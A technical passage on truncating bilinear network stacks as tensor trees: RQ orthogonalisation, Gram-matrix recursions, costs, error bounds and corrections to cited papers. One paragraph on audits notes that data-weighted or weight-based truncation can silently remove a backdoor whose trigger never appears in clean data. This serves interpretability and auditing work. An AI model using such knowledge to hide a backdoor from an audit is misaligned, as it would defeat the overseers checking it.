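The RQ decomposition writes a matrix $X$ as a product $CQ$, where $C$ is triangular and the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Textbooks write $R$ for the triangular factor, but here $R$ already stands for a weight matrix.

### The upward pass

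In the example, the first core is a matrix with one row each for $a$ and $b$ and one column for each of the products $x_1x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_2x_1$ and $x_2x_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand factor becomes the new core, and its outputs are now $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The left-hand factor moves up into both input legs of the second core and changes $\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.001)$ into $\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.1)$, since $0.001\cdot10\cdot10=0.1$. Written as a single row, the second core is $(1,0,0,0.1)$, which has length 1.005. RQ divides the row by this length and multiplies the unembedding by 1.005. These steps leave the function unchanged.

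Each core is now an isometry, so contracting it with its own copy over both input legs gives the identity matrix. Whole branches then have the same property, so every matrix in the Gram recursion for inner products becomes the identity. The norm of the whole tensor therefore equals the norm of the unembedding.

The reduced RQ decomposition can also narrow a bond without introducing error. In a network of width 256 with ten inputs plus the constant, it narrows bond 0 from 256 values to 11.

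### The downward pass

Because the branch below a bond is an isometry, the singular values of the cut equal those of the rest of the tree alone. The rest still has many branches of its own, but they are isometries too. When we contract the rest with its copy to get the Gram matrix, all these branches turn into identity matrices. What remains is the path from the bond up to the output, with one core per layer. Each bond's Gram matrix therefore follows from that of the bond above it:

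$$\Gamma^{(\ell-1)}_{jj'}=\sum_{p,p',k}A^{(\ell)}_{pjk}\,\Gamma^{(\ell)}_{pp'}\,A^{(\ell)}_{p'j'k},\qquad \Gamma^{(L)}=U^\top U .$$

In the example $\Gamma^{(2)}$ is the single number 1.01, and the next step gives

$$\Gamma^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

So $a$ has a hundred times the weight of $b$, and we drop $b$. The trace is again 1.01, because the eigenvalues at every bond add up to the squared tree norm.

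Dooms and colleagues call these eigenvalues singular values, but they are the squares of the singular values, which matters when choosing a cutoff. The singular values here are 1 and 0.1, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. A cutoff at 5% of the largest singular value should keep $b$, but someone who read 0.01 as a singular value would drop it.

### The projection

The eigenvectors in $V^{(\ell)}$ are the bond's directions, ordered by how much they contribute to the global tensor. To project, we keep the first few columns and contract them into the core below the bond and into both input legs of the core above. Here the Gram matrix is diagonal, so the projection deletes $b$. After the projection, the first layer outputs $x_1^2$, the second core is the number $1/1.005$, the unembedding is 1.005, and the stack computes $x_1^4$. In a trained network, a kept direction is usually a mixture of many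 units.

Dooms and colleagues state that the truncated network keeps the isometric property. The example contradicts this, because the second core now has length 0.995 instead of 1. A core stays isometric only if the truncation leaves the bond below it intact. Computing exact singular values for the truncated stack requires running the upward pass again.

### Why one projector serves every copy

In the unfolded tree of a three-layer stack, the four bonds occur 1, 2, 4 and 8 times, 15 copies in total, but ODT computes only four projectors. One projector per bond is enough because all copies of a bond have the same Gram matrix. The bond just below the unembedding occurs once. Each core below it is symmetrised, so swapping its two input legs changes nothing and both legs get the same Gram matrix. The same argument applies at each layer down to the embedding. The upward pass preserves the symmetry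 because it contracts the same $C$ into both legs and then only mixes the core's outputs.

The argument fails without symmetrisation. Let the top layer compute $y=z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are orthonormal as tensors, and suppose its core takes $z_1$ from the left leg and $z_2$ from the right. The left leg has Gram matrix $\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ and the right leg $\operatorname{diag}(0,1)$. Each leg needs only one direction, but the two directions differ, so applying the left projector to both legs gives $y=0$. The symmetrised core has Gram matrix $\operatorname{diag}(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ on both legs, so a stack that reuses its layers has to keep both directions. Reusing one layer for all copies can therefore require a larger bond dimension than a tree whose branches can differ.

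Reuse also explains why ODT gathers the norm at the top. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) gives an algorithm that orthogonalises a tree with respect to any chosen node. In a bilinear stack, however, moving the norm to a lower bond would change the cores along one path but not their copies elsewhere, so the tree would no longer represent a stack of layers. The bond below the unembedding is the only one that occurs once, so it is the only place the norm can sit without breaking the repetition.

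### Time and memory

Suppose every bond has dimension $h$. A core has $h^3$ entries, and as a matrix it has $h$ rows and $h^2$ columns. The steps for one layer take the following work:

| Step | Multiplications, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| RQ of an $h\times h^2$ matrix | $h^2\cdot h^2=h^4$ |
| Contracting $C$ or $V$ into one leg of a core | $h^3\cdot h=h^4$ |
| Gram matrix of the next bond | $h^4$ |
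| Eigenvectors of an $h\times h$ matrix | $h^3$ |

The total time over all layers is $O(Lh^4)$. The core in use takes $O(h^3)$ memory, or $O(Lh^3)$ if all the cores stay in memory.

At width 256, $h^4$ is $4.3\times10^9$ and a core takes 134 megabytes in double precision, so a laptop is enough. At width 4,096, $h^4$ multiplications take less than five minutes at $10^{12}$ per second, but a core takes 550 gigabytes, so memory is the tighter limit. Dooms and colleagues also name memory as the main bottleneck for wide models.

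Neither figure is a hard limit, because one can do the same calculation without building the cores. Let $G$ be the Gram matrix of the branch below a bond, computed by the recursion for inner products, and let $\tilde\Gamma$ be the Gram matrix of everything above the bond, both in the stack's original coordinates. The eigenvalues of $G\tilde\Gamma$ are then the squared singular values of the bond. In the example, $G=\operatorname{diag}(1,100)$ and $\tilde\Gamma=\operatorname{diag}(1,0.0001)$, so their product is $\operatorname{diag}(1,0.01)$, as before. If a layer forms about $h$ products, its matrices $D$, $L$ and $R$ are enough to compute both Gram matrices in $O(h^3)$ time and $O(h^2)$ memory. Unlike RQ, however, this method has to invert a factor of $G$ to build the smaller layers, which magnifies rounding errors when a layer's outputs are nearly dependent.

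Keeping the matrices also gives a smaller result. If the bonds shrink from 256 to 80, an explicit core has 512,000 entries, more than the 196,608 weights of the original layer. Projecting $D$, $L$ and $R$ instead leaves 61,440 weights. The projected layer still computes 256 products, but its input and output vectors are shorter.

### Where the procedure comes from

ODT adapts the hierarchical singular value decomposition, a method from numerical analysis. Dooms and colleagues credit it to a 2009 paper by Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov and to Grasedyck's 2010 paper *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors*. Grasedyck's version arranges a tensor's indices in a binary tree and takes the singular vectors at each cut of the tree. It reduces to the ordinary SVD when the tensor has two indices, and with more indices it gives approximations that Grasedyck calls almost best, along with a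 rigorous error analysis.

Truncating a tensor takes far less work when it is already a tree of cores than when it is a plain table of numbers, as *A Semi-Lagrangian Adaptive Rank (SLAR) Method for High-Dimensional Vlasov Dynamics* (2025) explains. For a plain table, Grasedyck's algorithms go from the root to the leaves or from the leaves to the root, and both need the full table. The root-to-leaves version takes about $N^{3d/2}$ operations for $d$ indices with $N$ values each, which would be $8\times10^{28}$ for one output of a three-layer stack of width 256. For a tree of cores, a recursion over Gram matrices truncates the tensor in $O(dNr^2+dr^4)$ operations, where $r$ is the largest bond dimension. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) also truncates such trees without forming the large cut matrices.

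A trained stack is always in the second situation, so ODT can use the same recursion. *Optimization on the Hierarchical Tucker manifold* (2014) gives this recursion explicitly. It starts with 1 at the root and contracts each Gram matrix with the core below it and a copy of that core, which is ODT's downward pass. ODT adds the symmetrisation and the reuse. A general tree has a separate core at every node, so the computation grows with the number of leaves, $d=2^L$. A ten-layer stack unfolds into 1,023 cores, but with reuse ODT processes only ten.

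Every variant of the hierarchical SVD recovers the tensor exactly if nothing is truncated. Truncation can make the result depend on the variant and on the order of the steps, as *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) notes, because each SVD then works on a tensor that earlier cuts have changed. ODT finds all its projectors from the untruncated stack before inserting any of them, so the order of insertion doesn't matter, but no projector adjusts to the errors that the others introduce.

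### Truncating before the whole network is in place

One can also truncate each bond on the way up, as soon as its layer is ready, instead of waiting for the full isometric form. Later steps then handle smaller tensors. Cutting a bond from 256 to 64 shrinks the next core from 256 by 256 by 256 to 256 by 64 by 64, which reduces both its memory and the computation for its RQ by a factor of 16. But this method chooses which directions to keep based only on the layers below. In the example, it drops $a$ and loses 99.5% of the norm.

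Physicists routinely truncate this way when they simulate quantum systems, and it works there because quantum evolution is unitary. It preserves the distance between any two states, so an error made now has the same size at the end. Vidal's time-evolution algorithm can therefore cut the bonds back after every operation without using information about later steps. Bilinear layers don't have to preserve distances. In the example, the second layer multiplies $a^2$ by 1 and $b^2$ by 0.001, so equal errors in the two terms end up with different sizes.

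*Certified Quantum Schrödinger Control via Hierarchical Tucker Models* (2026) applies this scheme to states stored as trees, truncating after every time step. If the singular values fall exponentially, the loss in each step has an upper limit that falls exponentially with the rank and is the same for all steps. So the method depends on assumptions about the singular values as well as on the unitary evolution.

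Truncating early is often unavoidable because the tensors would otherwise grow too large. Adding two trees, for instance, adds their bond dimensions. *Multilevel Adaptive-Rank Methods for Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (2026) recommends truncating between additions instead of forming the whole sum first. For a sum of $s$ trees with bond dimension $r$, the work at the inner nodes then grows like $s^2r^4+s^3r^3$, whereas compressing the full sum takes about $(sr)^4$. With ten trees of bond dimension 50, truncating between additions takes about 80 times less work, ignoring constants.

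Repeated truncation can also interfere with the convergence of an iterative calculation. *Iterative thresholding low-rank time integration for high-dimensional problems* (2026) describes soft thresholding as an alternative that preserves convergence better. Soft thresholding lowers every singular value by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero, so a small change in the tensor can't suddenly add or remove a direction at full strength. It also weakens the directions it keeps. With a threshold of 0.2, the singular values 1 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0, and the error is more than 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the cut in the example. This makes soft thresholding a poor choice for compressing a finished network once.

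The bonds of a bilinear stack don't grow during the upward pass, so ODT can put the whole network in isometric form before truncating. This isn't possible if the network's diagram contains loops, for example through attention, because such a network has no exact isometric form.

Physicists model two-dimensional materials with grids of tensors, which contain loops. One standard way to contract such a grid is boundary contraction, which treats the first row as a chain and multiplies the other rows into it one by one. In a grid with bond dimension 4, the chain would reach a bond dimension of $4^{10}$, about a million, after ten rows, so the method compresses the chain after every row. Each compression is accurate for the rows absorbed so far, but a later row may amplify what the compression discarded.

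A method intermediate between the two truncates one layer at a time but takes the later layers into account. Eigel and colleagues describe such a method for their compositions of chains, compressing the chain inside each layer. They work backwards from the last layer and divide each layer's error tolerance by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, which are the largest factors by which those layers can stretch a difference between two inputs.

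In the running example, this method's error bounds are valid but loose. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the second layer has a Lipschitz constant of about 2, almost entirely because of $a$. Dropping $b$ changes the first layer's output by up to 10, so the method bounds the error in $y$ by 20, although the true error is at most 0.1. For dropping $a$, the bound is 2 and the true error is at most 1. No single constant captures that the second layer amplifies $a$ and barely depends on $b$. The Gram matrix from above has a separate value for every direction, so ODT ranks $a$ and $b$ correctly.

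### Weighting the directions by data

ODT measures size by the Frobenius norm, which weights all input directions equally, so its result depends on the units of the inputs. If we replace $x_2$ by $u=x_2/2$ in the example, the function becomes $x_1^4+1.6\,u^4$ and the Gram matrix becomes $\operatorname{diag}(1,\,2.56)$. ODT now keeps $b$ and drops $a$, although the network computes the same output for the same physical input. The choice of appended constant has a similar effect.

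Using data removes this arbitrariness. The simplest way is to measure the second moments of the inputs, $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, multiply the embedding by the square root of $\Sigma$ before running ODT, and undo the multiplication afterwards. Suppose $x_1$ is always $\pm\tfrac12$ and $x_2$ always $\pm2$, with random signs. The tensor entries $a$ and $b$ become $0.0625$ and $1.6$, so the weighted truncation drops $a$. The true output on these inputs is always 1.6625. Dropping $a$ gives 1.6, an error of 4%, while dropping $b$ would give 0.0625, an error of 96%.

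The weighting keeps the tree intact because it treats the $2^L$ copies of the input as separate random draws. In the network all the copies are the same input, which can change the ranking. Let $z_1=x_1^2$, $z_2=x_1x_2$, $z_3=x_3x_4$ and $y=0.2\,z_1^2+z_2z_3$, with independent standard Gaussian inputs, so $\Sigma$ is the identity. The eigenvalues of the bond are 0.04 for $z_1$ and 0.0625 each for $z_2$ and $z_3$, so ODT drops $z_1$ first. But the average of $x_1^8$ is 105, so dropping $z_1$ causes a mean squared error of $0.04\cdot105=4.2$, while dropping $z_2$ causes an error of only 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the exact average for any input distribution. It needs the moments of order $2\cdot2^L$, which is 16 for three layers, and like the Gaussian average it breaks the tree shape, so the downward pass no longer applies.

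One can also run the network on data and analyze the activations at the bond, usually with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. This accounts for the data and the layers below the bond, but not the layers above. With standard Gaussian inputs, the mean square of $b$ is 300 and that of $a$ is 3, so the leading component is almost exactly $b$, and this has the same flaw as judging by the first layer alone. A data-based criterion has to include the effect on the output, for instance by measuring how much the output changes when a direction is removed. Dooms and colleagues list the use of data in the decomposition as ongoing work.

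The right criterion depends on what the smaller network is for. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) leave the error measure open for this reason in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They write that measuring error on naturally occurring data captures agreement with observed behaviour, while measuring it on interventions (deliberately changed inputs or activations) tests whether an explanation is causally faithful. For compression alone, natural data is the sensible choice, since the truncation then uses no bond dimension on inputs that never occur.

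The same saving is a risk in an audit. If $x_2$ is zero throughout the dataset, a data-weighted truncation drops $b$ with no measured error, and the smaller network's output doesn't depend on $x_2$. A backdoor that responds to a mark absent from every clean image could disappear in the same way. Weight-based truncation doesn't depend on the dataset in this way, but it can still remove a backdoor whose share of the norm is small. The unweighted version of ODT also drops $b$, and at the input $(0,3)$ the original stack outputs 8.1 while the truncated one outputs 0.

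## How truncation errors add up, and what an error bound guarantees

In a three-layer stack, ODT inserts a projector at 15 places in the unfolded tree, and each projector removes part of the global tensor. To choose how many directions to keep, we need to know how these 15 errors combine, and there is a short rule for this with a complete proof. Relating the combined error to the network's outputs is harder, and a small combined error such as 1% guarantees much less about the outputs than it might seem to.

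### Squared errors add at most

Let $T$ be the global tensor and $N$ the number of bond copies in the unfolded tree. Truncating one copy applies an orthogonal projection $\Pi$ to $T$, which keeps the part of $T$ that passes through the kept directions and removes the rest. The removed part is perpendicular to the kept part, and its squared norm, $w=\|T-\Pi T\|^2$, is the discarded weight of that bond.

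Now insert the projectors one at a time, starting at the top of the tree. When we reach a bond, the branch below it is still in its original isometric form, so inserting the projector has the same effect as applying $\Pi$ to the whole tensor. The truncated stack is therefore $T'=\Pi_N\cdots\Pi_2\Pi_1T$. Its error splits into two parts:

$$T-T'=(T-\Pi_NT)+\Pi_N\,(T-\Pi_{N-1}\cdots\Pi_1T).$$

The part on the left contains only what $\Pi_N$ removes, and the part on the right only what $\Pi_N$ keeps. They are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. A projection never lengthens anything, so dropping the $\Pi_N$ in front of the bracket can only increase the total:

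$$\|T-T'\|^2\le w_N+\|T-\Pi_{N-1}\cdots\Pi_1T\|^2 .$$

Repeating the step removes one projector at a time and leaves the sum of all the discarded weights. The projections don't need to commute. Every $w$ refers to the original tensor, and ODT also computes its singular values from that tensor.

Bond $\ell$ occurs $2^{L-\ell}$ times, so the total is

$$\|T-T'\|^2\le\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}2^{L-\ell}\,w_\ell .$$

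In the stack that computes $y=x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$, dropping $b$ discards a weight of 0.01 at each of two copies. The bound on the squared error is therefore 0.02, but the actual squared error is 0.01 because both truncations remove the same tensor entry. Relative to the norm, the bound on the error is 14% and the actual error is 10%.

### The tolerance for each bond

Adding up the copies of all the bonds gives $N=1+2+\dots+2^L=2^{L+1}-1$. To keep the relative error of the whole tensor within $\varepsilon$, it is enough to discard at most a share $\varepsilon^2/N$ of the total weight at each bond, which is a relative error of at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$ per bond.

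| Layers | Bond copies $N$ | $\sqrt N$ | Share of weight each bond may discard for $\varepsilon=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3.9 | $6.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 10 | 2,047 | 45 | $4.9\times10^{-8}$ |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 1,448 | $4.8\times10^{-11}$ |

With ten layers, the allowed share is already about as small as the rounding error of single precision.

The number of directions we must keep at each bond depends on how fast the singular values fall. If each is half the one before it and we want a total error of 10%, every bond needs 6 directions with three layers, 9 with ten and 14 with twenty. If instead the $i$-th singular value is proportional to $1/i$, a bond of width 256 needs about 200 directions with three layers, and with ten layers we can't drop any.

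Only truncated bonds count toward the error bound. *Higher-order principal component analysis for the approximation of tensors* (2017) gives the same result for general trees, with an error constant whose square, in the ideal case, is the number of truncated nodes. We can also divide the tolerance unevenly. If each layer gets an equal share of the squared error, the top bond can have a relative error of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{L+1}$, which for ten layers is $\varepsilon/3.3$ instead of $\varepsilon/45$. Bond 0 then has to meet $\varepsilon/106$. This helps when the singular values have long tails at the upper bonds but not at the lower ones.

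The bound is mainly useful for choosing the bond dimensions, because once the smaller stack exists, the Gram recursion gives its exact distance from the original in the tree norm.

### Distance from the best possible truncation

The same count limits how far ODT can fall short of the best tree with the same bond dimensions. Let $Y$ be any tensor that such a tree can represent. At every cut, $Y$ has at most the allowed rank, so by the Eckart–Young theorem the discarded weight there is at most $\|T-Y\|^2$. Adding up the $N$ cuts gives

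$$\|T-T'\|\le\sqrt N\,\|T-Y\| .$$

Such a factor is called a quasi-optimality factor. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* lists the known quasi-optimality factors for a tensor with $d$ indices. The Tucker format in the table joins a single core to one matrix per index.

| Format | Factor | 3 layers ($d=9$) | 10 layers ($d=1{,}025$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | $\sqrt d$ | 3.0 | 32 |
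| Tensor train (chain) | $\sqrt{d-1}$ | 2.8 | 32 |
| Balanced hierarchical tree | $\sqrt{2d-3}$ | 3.9 | 45 |

A stack has $2^L$ input indices and one output index, so $d=2^L+1$ and $2d-3=2^{L+1}-1$. For large $d$, the ratio between the factors is at most about $\sqrt2$, so they give little reason to prefer one format. The bond dimensions each format needs matter far more.

A cleverer analysis of the same algorithms can't improve these factors much. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Approximation Guarantee* (Fahrbach and Ghadiri, 2025) proves that the Tucker factor is essentially exact. The proof uses a symmetric tensor for which the algorithm makes the same bad choice for every index. For three indices, the best earlier examples reached a ratio of 1.40 in squared error, while the upper bound is 3.

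ODT makes one choice for all copies of a bond, so this tensor is a natural test for it. With eight indices, it is the tensor of

$$y=c\,x_1^8+8\,x_2x_3^7,\qquad c^2=1.01 .$$

A three-layer stack of width 3 can compute this. It starts with $u=x_1$, $v=x_2$ and $w=x_3$, and each layer replaces them with $u^2$, $2vw$ and $w^2$. The global tensor has one entry $c$ and eight entries of 1, one for each position of $x_2$ among the factors. At bond 0 the eigenvalues are 1.01 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ and 7 for $x_3$. If we keep two directions, ODT drops $x_2$. This removes all eight entries of 1, since each uses $x_2$, and the relative error is 94%. Dropping $x_1$ instead would give an error of only 33%.

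The additive bound is exact in this example. Eight copies each discard a weight of 1, and the squared error is 8 because each copy removes a different entry. In $x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$, the two copies remove the same entry.

Adjusting each choice to the earlier ones doesn't improve the worst-case factor. Fahrbach and Ghadiri prove the same factor for an algorithm that truncates one index at a time and for one that keeps refining its answer. In *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems*, Amsel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) derive a factor of $m-1$ in squared error for any tree of $m$ tensors. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a smaller factor, and their list of open problems, updated in August 2026, includes finding one or showing that none exists.

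Quasi-optimality bounds ODT's error only relative to trees that approximate the same tensor. A different tensor can compute the same function with narrower bonds. For example, ODT can't reduce the middle bond of $y=(x_1^2)(x_2^2)$ to one direction without error, but the same function written as $(x_1x_2)^2$ needs only one direction. The best stack of that width therefore has zero error, so no finite multiple of its error bounds ODT's.

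### The criterion in the ODT paper

Dooms and colleagues give a rule for choosing the bond dimensions and say that it follows the proofs for the hierarchical SVD. With $\Gamma$ for the Gram matrix of a bond and $\Gamma'$ for its truncated version, they require

$$\|\Gamma\|_F^2-\|\Gamma'\|_F^2\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}\,\|\Gamma\|_F^2$$

at every bond, and conclude that the relative error of the global tensor is at most $\varepsilon$. The count in the denominator is correct. The norm is the problem. The eigenvalues of $\Gamma$ are the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$, so its squared Frobenius norm is $\sum_i\sigma_i^4$. The proof needs $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$.

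For example, the middle bond of $y=x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$ has $\Gamma=\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, and there are seven bond copies. Dropping the 0.01 entry lowers the squared Frobenius norm from 1.0001 to 1, so the printed criterion allows it for every $\varepsilon$ above 0.0265. For $\varepsilon=0.027$, the paper would bound the error at 2.7%, but the true error is 9.95%. This counterexample is this reference's own calculation, not a published correction.

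The corrected rule uses the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues:

$$\operatorname{tr}\Gamma-\operatorname{tr}\Gamma'\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}\,\operatorname{tr}\Gamma .$$

In the example, it allows us to drop $b$ only when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.263. This is cautious, because it sets aside a share of the error for all seven copies although only two lose anything. The mistake probably arises because the paper calls the eigenvalues of $\Gamma$ singular values. The printed rule would be right if they were singular values.

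The printed rule is always too permissive. Every kept $\sigma_i^2$ is at least as large as every discarded one, so squaring the eigenvalues again shrinks the discarded part relative to the kept part. When the spectrum has a long tail, the rule greatly understates the error. In the spectrum from the section on bond dimension, one direction has 90% of the weight and 1,000 others share the remaining 10%. Keeping only the strong direction satisfies the printed rule for a three-layer stack at $\varepsilon=1.4\%$, but by the Eckart–Young theorem, no tensor with a single direction at that bond has a relative error below 32%.

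The accuracies that Dooms and colleagues report after truncation don't depend on this rule, since they measured them by running the truncated networks.

### From the norm to the output

With the corrected rule, $\|T-T'\|\le\varepsilon\|T\|$ is a theorem. People who truncate a network usually also want the smaller stack to behave like the original, so that an explanation of the smaller one also explains the original. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their weight-based similarity turns the verification of faithfulness into "a solved algebraic problem", but their theorem covers only a similarity of exactly 1 with full symmetrisation. The polynomial $x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$ and its truncation $x_1^4$ have a similarity of 0.995, yet at the input $(0,3)$ the original outputs 8.1 and the truncation outputs 0.

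What does the norm error say about one input? Let $E=T-T'$ and let $n=2^L$ be the degree. The difference between the two outputs at $x$ is $E$ contracted with $n$ copies of $x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|\le\|E\|\;|x|^{\,n}.$$

This holds for every input, and nothing in it depends on data. The trouble is the power. A lifted input $(1,x)$ has norm $\sqrt{1+|x|^2}$, which is never below 1, so the factor never helps and usually hurts:

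| Norm of the lifted input | 3 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only at $x=0$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 21 | $4\times10^{10}$ |
| 2 | 256 | $4.3\times10^{9}$ | $1.2\times10^{77}$ |
| 16 | $4.3\times10^{9}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.8\times10^{308}$ |

A norm of 16 is typical for 256 independent standard Gaussian inputs. Dividing all inputs by 16 doesn't help, because the tensor of the rescaled network is larger by the same factor.

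Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, but one follows from the output bound. For the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss of a classifier, the gradient with respect to the output scores has length at most $\sqrt2$. The loss on one input therefore changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|E\|\,|x|^n$, which grows with the same power of $|x|$ as the output bound. The predicted class also can't change if this quantity is smaller than the gap between the top two scores.

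For long tails, a sharper version is available. The $n$ copies of $x$ form a product across every cut, so at a single cut the dropped part acts like a matrix with one vector on either side. Such a matrix can't contribute more than its largest singular value times the lengths of the vectors. Working from the top of the tree down, every later projection acts on only one side of the cut, so the argument still holds, and summing over all copies gives

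$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|\le|x|^{\,n}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}2^{L-\ell}s_\ell ,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the largest singular value dropped at bond $\ell$. In the long-tailed spectrum above, with the total norm set to 1, each dropped singular value is 0.01, while the root of the discarded weight is 0.32. One copy then contributes 0.01 to this bound. For the stack $x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$ the older bound is better, 0.14 against 0.2, so it is worth computing both. Neither removes the power of $|x|$.

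### Outputs are often far smaller than the norm

A relative error of $\varepsilon$ in the tensor does not guarantee a relative error of $\varepsilon$ in the output. The bound on the output error, $\|E\|\,|x|^n$, is $\varepsilon$ times $\|T\|\,|x|^n$. But $\|T\|\,|x|^n$ is only an upper limit on the original output, and most inputs give outputs far below it.

For a network with one output and an input $x$ of length 1, the output is $\|T\|$ times the cosine of the angle between $T$ and the tensor product of $n$ copies of $x$. With 256 input values and degree $n=8$, the symmetric tensors form a space of $\binom{263}{8}\approx5.1\times10^{14}$ dimensions. In a space of $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one has a root-mean-square value of $1/\sqrt D$. For a random symmetric tensor, the typical output is therefore about $2\times10^7$ times smaller than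 $\|T\|$.

If a truncation removes 1% of this tensor's norm, the bound permits an output error more than 200,000 times the typical output. To guarantee an error of at most 10% of the typical output, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $4\times10^{-9}$. The Gram recursion can't confirm an $\varepsilon$ that small in double precision, because it resolves relative distances only down to about $10^{-8}$.

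The permitted error is a worst case, and a random truncation error wouldn't reach it. If $E$ points in a random direction, its output is also $2\times10^7$ times smaller than its norm, so the relative error in the output is again about $\varepsilon$. The relative norm error is therefore a reasonable guess for the relative output error on inputs unrelated to the weights.

Training probably aligns the tensor with the data, which would make the outputs on data larger than in the random case and the bound less loose. But the error can also align with particular inputs. For example, truncating the stack $x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$ to $x_1^4$ leaves an error tensor of norm 0.1. At the input $(0,3)$, $|x|^4$ is 81, so the bound is 8.1, and the output changes by exactly that amount.

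### Parts that cancel

The tree norm also counts parts of the tensor that cancel as functions, so the output bound can be too large, but it still holds. The same parts inflate $\|T\|$, so a small relative error in the tensor does not guarantee a small relative error in the function.

For example, take two layers that compute

$$y=(x_1^2)(x_2^2)-(x_1x_2)^2+0.1\,x_3^4 .$$

The first two terms cancel for every input, so the network computes $0.1\,x_3^4$, but both terms still count towards the tree norm. The middle bond has singular values $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $0.1$, and the squared tree norm is 0.76. If we reduce the bond from four directions to three, ODT removes $x_3^2$. The relative error in the tree norm is $0.1/\sqrt{0.76}\approx11\%$, but the truncated network outputs 0 for every input.

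The absolute bound is still correct, since the output changes by $0.1\,x_3^4$, which is at most $0.1\,|x|^4$, but it is wrong to conclude that 89% of the network survives. A trained stack is unlikely to waste this much of its norm, especially with weight decay, which penalises weights that don't lower the loss. With two layers, one can check this by computing the symmetrised norm.

### Averages over Gaussian inputs

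One way to answer these objections is to use the Gaussian-weighted norm of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. Applied to $E$, it gives the root-mean-square difference between the two networks over standard Gaussian inputs. It involves no power of $|x|$, and the parts of $E$ that cancel do not contribute.

It handles both small examples correctly. For $x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$, the mean square of the output is 107.85 and the mean square of the error is 1.05, so the relative error is 9.9%. For the stack with the cancelling products, the relative error is 100%.

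The Gram recursion can't evaluate this norm for two or more layers. At high degrees, an average can also be a poor description of a typical input. For example, three layers can compute $x_1^8$, which has a root-mean-square value of 1,424 for a Gaussian input, but half of all inputs give less than 0.043. Rare large inputs determine almost the whole average, so two networks could agree closely in this norm and differ by a large factor on most inputs, or differ greatly in this norm and agree closely on most inputs. Functions that spread over many input coordinates vary less, because the norm of a 256-dimensional Gaussian vector is nearly constant.

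Real inputs aren't Gaussian either. Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and the directions in which they vary may be few.

### Error measured on data

The norm can also depend on the actual inputs. Eigel and colleagues use such a norm for their compositions of chains, where each layer adds a correction $\psi_k(x)$ to its input $x$. They want the root-mean-square output error over a given input distribution to stay below a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$. They split this allowed error equally among the layers, then divide each layer's share by the later layers' Lipschitz constants. They estimate the required averages by sampling and the Lipschitz constants from gradients, so in practice the guarantee is partly statistical.

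The paper's formula also needs a correction. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the compressed correction alone, but the paper's lemma requires the constant of the whole layer, which adds its input to the correction. A later layer whose correction is zero passes errors on unchanged, yet the printed formula would then allow an error of any size in the layers before it. With the constant of the whole layer, the argument works and bounds the error relative to the size of the final hidden state.

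The error bound from this approach also grows with depth. A layer that squares a number between $-1$ and 1 has Lipschitz constant 2, so an error in the output of the first of ten such layers can grow by a factor of $2^9=512$ over the other nine.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues object to relying on data at all, because a simplified network can use approximate shortcuts to reproduce activations almost perfectly and still compute them differently from the original.

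### Sampling as the baseline

The simplest way to learn how much a truncation changes a network is to run the original and truncated networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs. At width 256, a forward pass takes about 200,000 multiplications per layer, while each of ODT's main steps takes about $4.3\times10^9$. With the same number of multiplications as one such step, we can run both networks on some 10,000 inputs. If the output differences are roughly Gaussian, this gives their mean square to within about 1.5%. An analysis of the weights that is meant to establish average behaviour has to improve on this sampling estimate.

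The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses this comparison to test whether an analysis provides an understanding of a network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a network's output depends on three independent conditions all holding. This is so rare that sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate its probability. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about $3\times10^6$ samples. ARC's *AlgZoo* uses a practical measure, the mean squared error of an estimate as a function of the computation used.

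For typical inputs, the norm bound can be too large by a factor of millions, and more computation doesn't tighten it. But it also covers inputs that no one has sampled. If 10,000 random inputs show no failure, the failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution. This gives little assurance against an attacker who chooses the input, while the bound $\|E\|\,|x|^n$ still holds.

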